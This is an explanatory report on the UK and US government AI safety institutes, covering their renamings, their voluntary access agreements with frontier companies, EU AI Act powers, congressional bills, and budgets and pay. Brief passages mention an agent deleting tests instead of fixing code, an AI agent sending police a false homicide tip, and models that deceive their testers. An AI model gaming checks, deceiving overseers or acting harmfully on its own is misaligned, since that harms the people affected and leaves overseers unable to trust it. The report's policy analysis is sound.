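# Government AI safety institutes: how far they built public expertise outside the AI companies

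## What the institutes are and why governments set them up

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests the most capable artificial intelligence models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. The UK institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) and is part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. The US centre, now on its third name, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Neither body is a regulator, and private companies own nearly all the models that matter most to their work. People still disagree about whether this arrangement has given governments knowledge of their own or only a closer view of what the companies choose to show them.

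### Models, tests and forms of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier companies. Early British documents use the wider term "foundation model", which covers any AI system that learns from massive data sets. The UK government's April 2023 press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, gives ChatGPT and Google Bard as examples. Many models now also run as agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one.

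Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. If a programmer tells an agent to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent deletes the tests instead, the agent is misaligned, even though it may have been able to do the repair.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a released model refuse or block dangerous requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. To test ability, a tester might give a model twenty practice computers and count how many it breaks into. The count depends partly on elicitation, the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, so an unskilled tester will underestimate the model.

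How much an evaluation can establish also depends on the tester's access to the model. Through the public interface, the chat window or paid connection that any customer uses, an official can ask for that recipe and note whether the model refuses. This tests the safeguards but does not show what the model would have answered without them, and it happens after release, when everybody else has the model too. Testers therefore benefit from pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before the public gets it, and from a reduced-safeguard model, which is a version the developer supplies with refusals or filters weakened or removed. A chemist can then grade that version's answer to the same question.

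Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A tester who has them can run the model on government computers and retrain it. Frontier companies mostly keep their weights secret, but some developers publish them, and anyone can then test these open-weight models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026, so the US centre could assess it without Z.ai's permission. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the assessment among its news items.

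Reasoning records are the text a model writes while working towards an answer. For an agent, testers also want the log of what it did. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, used a flight booking to explain why in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A test that checks only whether the right booking exists at the end can pass an agent that made a huge mistake on the way. Internal documents, such as a company's memo about a model that misbehaved during training, contain information that outside testing would not recover, particularly if the company never released the model.

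Without an agreement with the developer or a law to compel access, a government can use only the public interface and any published weights.

### From a taskforce to two institutes

The UK institute began with a broader job than safety. In an April 2023 press release, the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce that would help the country "build and adopt" the next generation of safe AI. The investor Ian Hogarth became its chair in June. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Their statement to Parliament about the change described both the models' promise for growth and science and their "potential safety risks". The aim, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*, was to create the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier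 models.

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October. It opened on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) records a session on testing at the summit with leaders from ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee on 2 November, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan presented the change from taskforce to institute as a move to "a more permanent structure". The institute also had a narrower remit. It kept the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the search for public-sector uses of AI and the work of strengthening British AI capability stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023).

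The April announcement had promised a broader purpose than the one described in *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter published at the time by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The newsletter said that the body's purpose had "always been the same" through all its changes of name, namely to evaluate, discuss and mitigate risk. A body that must also help the country adopt AI companies' products has a different relationship with those companies from one that only looks for danger. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, lists Google DeepMind, whose models the institute would want to test, among the partners that had agreed to work with it. Within a few months the institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing.

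The White House announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST the same week, after President Biden's executive order on AI. According to TIME, both governments wanted the technical skill to judge for themselves how safe the most advanced models were. NIST develops guidance and standards that firms adopt voluntarily, and the US institute inherited that approach. NIST now describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" within the government for testing and joint research, which it arranges through voluntary agreements. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The UK's AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The two institutes are less alike than their shared origin suggests, so a finding about one doesn't automatically apply to the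 other.

| Date | Body | Name | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK institute | Foundation Model Taskforce | DSIT |
| 7 September 2023 | UK institute | Frontier AI Taskforce | DSIT |
| 2 November 2023 | UK institute | AI Safety Institute | DSIT |
| November 2023 | US centre | US AI Safety Institute | NIST, Department of Commerce |
| February 2025 | UK institute | AI Security Institute (AISI) | DSIT |
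| June 2025 | US centre | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST, Department of Commerce |
| July 2026 | UK institute | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cabinet Office |
| Autumn 2026 | US centre | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, Department of Commerce |

The UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office when a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of 22 July 2026 lists the institute among the functions to transfer. The American institute's latest name was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

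Other governments copied the model quickly. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched a network of such bodies. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement and looked like potential members, but Kenya took the last place that September. Ten members met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described them as "technical organisations". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they brought results from a first joint testing exercise and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content,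 meaning AI-made images, sound and text.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces. A network of this kind can spread skills between governments, but it cannot give members access to closed models, because the companies control it.

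### The case for a public tester

Ministers justified the UK institute mainly by pointing to their own surprise at advances in AI. The foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity", and the government's *AI Safety Institute* overview gives the mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances. Companies know more about their models than governments do, because they train them for months and run their own tests before anyone outside has seen them. A minister without technical staff learns of a model from the company's announcement on release day and can't judge whether its safety claims were made carefully.

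The companies also had little reason to look for bad news. A developer that tests its own model chooses the tests, decides how hard to push, and loses sales or time if the results are poor. These incentives can skew the results even if the developer is honest. The Associated Press drew a comparison with cars, which the US road safety agency crashes into walls before publishing the data and prescribing national standards. AI agents still have no standard testing process, Kapoor told the AP, and the industry largely polices itself.

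One criticism of the institutes accepts this reasoning but considers the remedy misplaced. If the danger is a technical flaw in the model, the fix is also technical, such as more training, a better filter or another round of tests, and only whoever holds the model's weights can apply it. A public body that describes risk in these terms will keep sending the problem back to the company, however independent its staff are, and will neglect the question of whether anyone should build or sell the product. The Associated Press mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. If this is treated as a defect in the model, the developer retrains it, but if it is treated as a decision to let software contact the police with no person prompting it, the matter belongs to legislators and courts.

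Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, made a related complaint to the Associated Press in November 2026. He objected that the Trump administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy, which he thinks overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He was criticising secrecy more than technical language, but he similarly fears that how the problem is described will determine who gets to deal with it. The UK institute's first agenda was wider than the criticism implies, since the Center for AI Safety lists "societal impacts" among its four areas of risk. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* interpreted the February 2025 renaming as a turn away from bias and free speech towards cybersecurity and crime.

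Defenders of the institutes can reply that, with a capable public tester, the company no longer decides alone whether there is a fault or whether a repair worked, even though it may hold the only tools for repair. A public tester can also do more than send faults back to the company, because it can conclude that no adequate repair exists. The UK institute came close to this in a letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026. According to the Reuters report *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times, the institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

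The reply seems to me-too-little on its own terms, though, and the car comparison shows why.

A crash test also treats danger as a property of the product, but the carmaker doesn't control the remedy, because the agency that runs the tests can set standards. Technical language does little harm when there is power to act on a finding. Without that power, a skilled tester can identify a problem, but the company decides what to do about it. The reply also doesn't address harms that come from how people use a model that works as its developer intended.

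### Two claims to test

Supporters of the institutes claim that expertise in evaluation and alignment has moved into government. Evidence for this would include specialists who join from the companies and stay, and test methods that the institutes devised and others adopted. The strongest evidence would be findings that a developer had missed or had not disclosed. Work on open-weight models also helps to test the claim, because it shows what public staff can do without a developer's help. Evidence against the claim would include tests that only repeat a company's own results, research that relies on company staff or tools, and departures that leave nobody able to continue the work. Government can also gain expertise without taking it from a company. Chris Summerfield, for example, came from Oxford University when he joined the UK institute early on as a research director.

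Sceptics claim that governments still depend on company goodwill. They would be right to the extent that companies can refuse or delay tests without consequences, or can choose which version testers see and for how long. Their case would be weaker if someone had used a law to compel disclosure, or if a government had held back a release because of its own tests. Good public tests of a closed model prove little either way, since they may exist only because the company agreed to them.

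Both claims can be true, and the British events of November 2026 give some support to each. Burnham's own institute had warned him about the limits of the companies' methods. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he also pressed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research. He then asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation of their models.

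## What laws and agreements let the institutes demand

Burnham could only ask, because Parliament has never given the UK institute statutory power to compel companies to do anything. Congress has given the US centre no such power either. Both bodies rely instead on statements, memoranda and orders, the earliest from November 2023, that set out what companies and governments intend to share. Whether these documents put officials in a stronger position than an ordinary customer depends on who hands over what, how long before release, and what happens to a company that refuses. In nearly every case, there is no stated consequence for refusing.

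### The summit promises

On 2 November 2023, the UK government published the understanding on testing reached at Bletchley Park. It took the form of a chair's statement, Britain's own summary of what the participants had accepted. Developers acknowledged a responsibility to design and carry out safety tests. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also test frontier models, before and after release, and planned to share the results with countries where people would use the models.

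That role belonged to the government of the country where a company develops its model, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. A clause preserved the responsibilities of governments in countries where companies merely deploy a model, but for American models Britain still relied on the company's goodwill or on Washington to share results. The statement does not commit any named company to give a model to a named body by a given date, and it sets no penalty. In a press release, the UK government presented the outcome as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe. That fairly described the principle, but the statement gave governments no new legal power.

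At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to a longer list of promises, which the UK government first published on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. More companies had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to assess the risks of its models, including "as appropriate, before and during training", and to keep those risks below thresholds defined in advance. Each also promised to publish how it was doing this, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

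The useful clause for a public tester covers information that companies don't publish. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes the clause, under which companies "should still share" more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments. This again favours Washington over London. The clause leaves open what information should go to which actors before and during training, and "should" is a weak basis for requesting an internal safety memo.

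Accountability under the Seoul commitments is largely internal. In the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, companies promise to develop and review their own governance frameworks and to give people the responsibility and resources to run them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the policies that twelve developers published after the summit and found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its word. That makes it hard for an institute to hold a company to its promises. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, triple the median of about 18%.

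### Agreements with single companies

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US centre. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do and usually have no legal force. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these two as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they set up a framework for giving the centre access to "major new models" from each company before and after public release. The parties would also study how to measure and reduce risks. The centre planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with the UK institute.

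This improved on the summit texts by naming a supplier, a recipient and a point in time. But NIST's public summary doesn't define "major" or specify whether testers would receive a model with reduced safeguards. It also sets no minimum testing period, so a company could meet the published terms by giving access the evening before launch.

Britain's published memoranda are looser, and testing takes up only a small part of each. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (13 February 2025), the company and DSIT will continue their research on capabilities and security risks through Anthropic's partnership with the institute. It does not oblige Anthropic to provide access to a model. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is a more tentative agreement, under which cooperation "may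 include" a new programme for sharing technical information and joint work on safety research and safeguards.

Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), it agreed to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The two sides would also exchange information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. The memorandum runs for 36 months. It doesn't specify whom the institute has priority over or whether it gets access before models are released.

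All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They also cover business beyond the institute's work. OpenAI's covers possible participation in data centre projects, and Google DeepMind's includes plans to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, named after Google's family of AI models. A company that withdrew might therefore damage its relations with a government it hoped to supply, although the Google DeepMind memorandum includes an assurance that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitive processes.

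On the same day, the institute and Google DeepMind announced a separate memorandum for research. Google DeepMind (2025) listed access to its proprietary models, data and ideas, along with joint publications. The AI Security Institute's notice, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, describes joint work by the two teams, beginning with ways to monitor a model's reasoning records for signs of misalignment. An official can request a model by name but would struggle to request an unpublished idea, so sharing ideas depends on scientists who want to work together.

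The terms of Microsoft's May 2026 agreement are less clear. The AI Security Institute's short notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, announced joint work on methods for evaluating high-risk abilities and safeguards, and research into how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts. Microsoft announced its British and American agreements together, and its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says they include collaborative work to test its frontier models. But the part specific to Britain concerns research on methods and includes no commitment to supply an unreleased model.

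The institute's access predates the memoranda. When it announced the Google DeepMind research agreement, the institute referred to two years of collaboration and to existing work on frontier model testing. The three published memoranda also leave room for separate binding agreements, which might cover confidentiality, for example. The public documents are therefore an incomplete guide to what officials see. Only a record of which models a company supplied, and whether it supplied them on time, can show whether it honours its agreements.

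The US centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. They also support testing in classified environments, where officials can use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking that they couldn't show a company's ordinary staff. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes.

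The announcement also mentions models with reduced safeguards, which the 2024 summary did not. NIST says developers "frequently provide" them, which is good news, but the choice remains with the developer. Developers also decide whether to make changes after a test, since NIST calls these "voluntary product improvements".

The centre had meanwhile renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Their publicly stated purpose had shifted from safety research towards national security and the state of international AI competition. Microsoft says that under its American agreement, its staff and NIST's will develop shared datasets, frameworks and procedures for adversarial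 testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Officials should learn a lot from this work, though partly by using tools that the company helped to build.

### The order of June 2026 and the September accord

President Trump set out a second route to early access on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, uses that process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together.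 This early release is meant to let defenders strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool.

Every step in this sequence is voluntary for the developer. Thirty days is the maximum, so an agency that received only three days would have no grounds for complaint. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which could be some time before the public does. Trump also included a clause at the end of the section that rules out using it to authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

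The 30 days were a compromise. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90, while some industry officials wanted 14. The lobbying firm also noted that the Secretary of Commerce was added to the consultation process only in the signed version. Commerce, the US centre's parent department, is therefore consulted, but the NSA decides which models are covered. The order is also narrower than the centre's own agreements. Its definition would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its testers, unless the model could also hack.

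Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reads more into the order than its wording requires. It describes the order as voluntary in form but building "significant institutional architecture", and as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. The last claim is doubtful because the centre's agreements came four weeks earlier. The claim about architecture is stronger. Although the order does not require developers to join the scheme, those that want banks and hospitals among their first users have a commercial reason to do so, because the scheme helps choose those users. An optional procedure can also become hard to avoid once competitors treat it as normal.

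Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gave 1 August as the deadline for the detailed framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a White House official as saying that the agencies had met the deadline and that talks on next steps were under way. Outsiders know that the tests concern hacking and are voluntary, but the government did not publish the framework, so they do not know what score makes a model dangerous enough to count.

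Publishing a hacking test would show attackers what to practise and developers what to train for, but keeping it secret makes mistakes harder to catch. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to check. She proposed having federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wanted NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Her plan would add time and cost, but more people with relevant skill and no stake in the product would review a model before the official signs off.

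Trump and six technology companies agreed to another voluntary text, the White House accord, on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing. Companies accept internal controls and hire outside auditors, who may see internal documents and other material that no public tester sees. However, the auditors are paid by the companies they examine, and their findings do not automatically reach the US centre. The accord may improve how companies run themselves, but it gives no public body a right to test a model.

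### What the European Commission can compel

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act regulates general-purpose models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these are insufficient to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

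The European Commission can fine a provider that fails to give it access to a model for an evaluation. The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company ignores a British official's request for a model, the official can ask again but can't impose a fine.

| Body | Basis for access | What it can compel | Stated consequence of refusal |
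|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Voluntary memoranda and partnerships | Nothing | None |
| US centre | Voluntary agreements | Nothing | None |
| NSA and partner agencies | Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing, though a developer may offer up to 30 days' access | None |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Hired by the company | Nothing | None |
| European Commission | AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Documents, information, access for evaluation and corrective measures | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

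The European Commission has a firmer legal claim to examine models than the US centre, but the US centre often gets access earlier. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market, so the Commission's powers apply mainly after release. The US centre has examined models that companies had not released. Even with a right to demand a model and its source code, a regulator short of specialists could have to rely on the developer to explain the results.

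### Bills in Washington, and a missing one in London

Several members of Congress want to write the American arrangements into law. The most modest bill, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give the US centre a legal foundation. The House Science, Space and Technology Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for six years. Obernolte called that sum insufficient but withdrew an amendment to raise it.

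Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to close. It would not by itself require companies to show the centre anything, and the provisions Roll Call described concern the centre's own name, money and staff. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a wider draft that would combine the centre's legal status with rules on frontier model safety and would override many state AI laws. Supporters of state regulation might not consider the federal measures worth the loss of those state laws.

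Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in June 2026, goes further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November. Developers would have to report AI incidents, submit to independent audits and carry out continuing safety assessments. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a company's activity presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. Tests before public release can miss the danger from internal use, since a company may run a powerful model on its own work for months without selling it to anyone.

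The American AI Security Act comes closest to compulsory pre-deployment testing. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about training, their own safety tests and their deployment plans. Reviewers would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

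Under the bill, a developer could generally deploy its model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government failed to finish its review in time. This exception protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but some models could go unexamined if many arrived in the same month. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

Other proposals include a testing process led by NIST, backed by Senator Mark Warner, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new federal agency. None is law. Crowell & Moring expected the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considered the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain with Trump in the White House. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so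 sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Britain has less written into law. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the government said only that it would "seek to establish" appropriate legislation. Ministers have yet to introduce a bill, and the UK institute still has no more right to a company's unreleased model than it had under Sunak.

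### Should testing be compulsory?

Voluntary agreements are faster to put in place than laws. The US centre signed its first agreements within ten months of its launch. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models more than five years later, by which time the technology had changed a good deal. Agreements are also easier to revise than statutes, and NIST said its 2026 terms were flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI.

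Defenders of voluntary terms also argue that companies share more with testers they trust. A company that regards the tester as a colleague may provide a model without safeguards, its own data and a researcher who can explain an odd result, while one that expects a hostile inspector will send every question through its lawyers and hand over only what the law lists. Microsoft made a version of this argument when it announced its agreements, saying that national security testing has to be collaborative because governments hold specialist knowledge that companies lack. Microsoft has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the record gives it some support. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations without any law forcing a company to take part.

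Gottheimer doesn't think voluntary testing can replace national security oversight, and he wants officials to examine powerful models before deployment whether or not the developer agrees. He told an audience in Washington on 17 November that private evaluators can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Competition is another reason to require reviews by law. A company that waits 30 days for officials to finish a review that protects everyone falls behind a rival that launches at once, whereas a legal duty would make both wait equally long. It would also cover the developers with the most to hide, who are the least likely to volunteer.

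After Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the access they agreed to at Bletchley, Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department, DSIT, whether voluntary commitments were enough (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). DSIT replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". This did not address the complaint, which was about what companies did after making such agreements.

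The argument from trust is persuasive for research but much weaker for basic access. Nobody can order a scientist to be forthcoming, and a statute that tried to list every useful form of cooperation would be out of date within months. But a law could set a minimum, such as a few weeks' access to a model with reduced safeguards and the developer's own test results, and leave deeper work to agreement. Google DeepMind signed its research memorandum with the UK institute four months after the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. This suggests that companies can be subject to binding rules in one place and still cooperate voluntarily in another, though the evidence is weak because the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone.

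Compulsory testing makes government incompetence more harmful. A weak test under a voluntary agreement wastes some of a developer's time, but a weak test that decides whether a product may launch can block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Liu's objection to the NSA both setting the standard and judging against it would matter more if companies had to obey the verdict. Gottheimer and Lawler would also give the reviews to the NSA, although the US centre has spent more than two years building a testing programme with the companies. Unless the NSA borrowed the centre's staff or methods, Congress could give one agency the power to demand models while much of the experience in testing them remained in another.

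## Money, staff and links with the companies

A government with the power to demand access to an AI model would still need people who can test it, and AI companies compete to hire the same people. Budgets and staff records show how many specialists each government could afford, what it paid them and how long some of the senior ones stayed. They don't show whether those specialists found anything a company had missed, though an institute without money and specialists would have been unlikely to do so.

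### What Britain spends

In April 2023 ministers promised £100 million for a taskforce that also had to help the country adopt AI, so that figure is a poor guide to what testing cost. Later figures cover the institute alone. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four, enough "to maintain current operations". That meant a 9% cut in the first of those four years and no increase for inflation afterwards, while the department's total research budget grew in real terms. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million for those four years came out of a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is mainly meant to promote economic growth.

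A year later, the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the money in his Budget (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). The Treasury did not say how many years it would cover. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. Healey also allocated £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue and will presumably compete with the institute for some staff.

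AISI also reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, through the AI Research Resource and the national supercomputing programme. Few public research bodies can offer this. The 2025 settlement paid for a twentyfold expansion of the Research Resource. Computers on this scale let staff run the largest open-weight models and train their own models for alignment experiments, but they are much less help with closed models.

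AISI said in June 2026 that it had over 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put the total in May 2026 at roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The two counts probably differ in whom they include. By either count, AISI's technical team is larger than any that the British government had for this work in early 2023.

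### What the United States spends

The US centre has far less money than the UK institute, whichever estimate is used. In November 2026 the Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. That ratio fits the £60 million Britain had planned before the Treasury's increase. According to *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the vendor Granted AI, the centre's funding has stayed at that level since 2024. NIST's budget officials put the figure at $11 million in June 2026. IFP, an American think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and calls it too small for the job.

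The administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's funding to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The money would pay for testing and research on cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analysis of Chinese models. But the stated aims also include the worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", which give the centre a reason to want the American products it tests to do well.

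The centre's budget has remained small even though leading figures in both parties say they want it to grow. An amendment that Representative Obernolte withdrew in June would have given the centre $100 million, according to FedScoop. He said nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, also told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources.

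At $195,000 each, roughly the top salary for a specialist at the UK institute, $10 million would pay for about 51 people and leave almost nothing for computing, travel or offices. The actual number of specialists must be lower unless they earn much less.

The centre can partly make up for this by bringing in experts from elsewhere. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outside experts to apply for federal jobs or to come as guest researchers, and the TRAINS Taskforce brings in specialists from other agencies. Experts on loan can make one test much better, but they have another employer to return to and take what they learned with them.

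Losing staff badly weakens a body this small. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that people had left the centre, and it had no permanent leader after one director lost the job within days and the next resigned. Its head of safety, Paul Christiano, also gave up that post in 2026. The UK institute lost senior scientists in the same period but had many more people to carry on their work.

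### Pay and hiring

Most technical job offers at the UK institute pay between £65,000 and £145,000, according to AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a standing advertisement for researchers. This pay combines a civil-service salary with a technical allowance. At the top grade, the salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The advertised job falls outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff.

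This arrangement is generous by civil service standards, but it has not kept up with market pay. An earlier advertisement, reproduced in ResumeGeni's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, has the same £145,000 ceiling with a base of £68,770. The institute has since raised the base by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount. The total salary of a specialist at the top grade therefore stayed the same, but employer pension contributions, which the institute pays only on the base, rose by about £1,700 a year.

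The New York Times reports that many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who turned down $2 million for the institute's top salary would earn about 90% less. Some described the job as a "tour of duty", which implies leaving after a few years. People who accept these terms are likely to care about the work, but the institute can't count on finding many of them or on keeping them once they have a mortgage and children.

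More money would not solve this by itself. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £66 million budget. The rest has to cover everyone else's pay, computing, contractors and research grants, but the ceiling still seems to result more from civil-service rules than from a shortage of funds. The Treasury's £120 million can therefore pay for more staff without bringing their salaries closer to those at the companies.

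The government has been more flexible about how it hires. Civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, which can take months. AI specialists expect to start work within a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the institute asked the commission, which regulates civil-service recruitment, for a way to avoid this delay.

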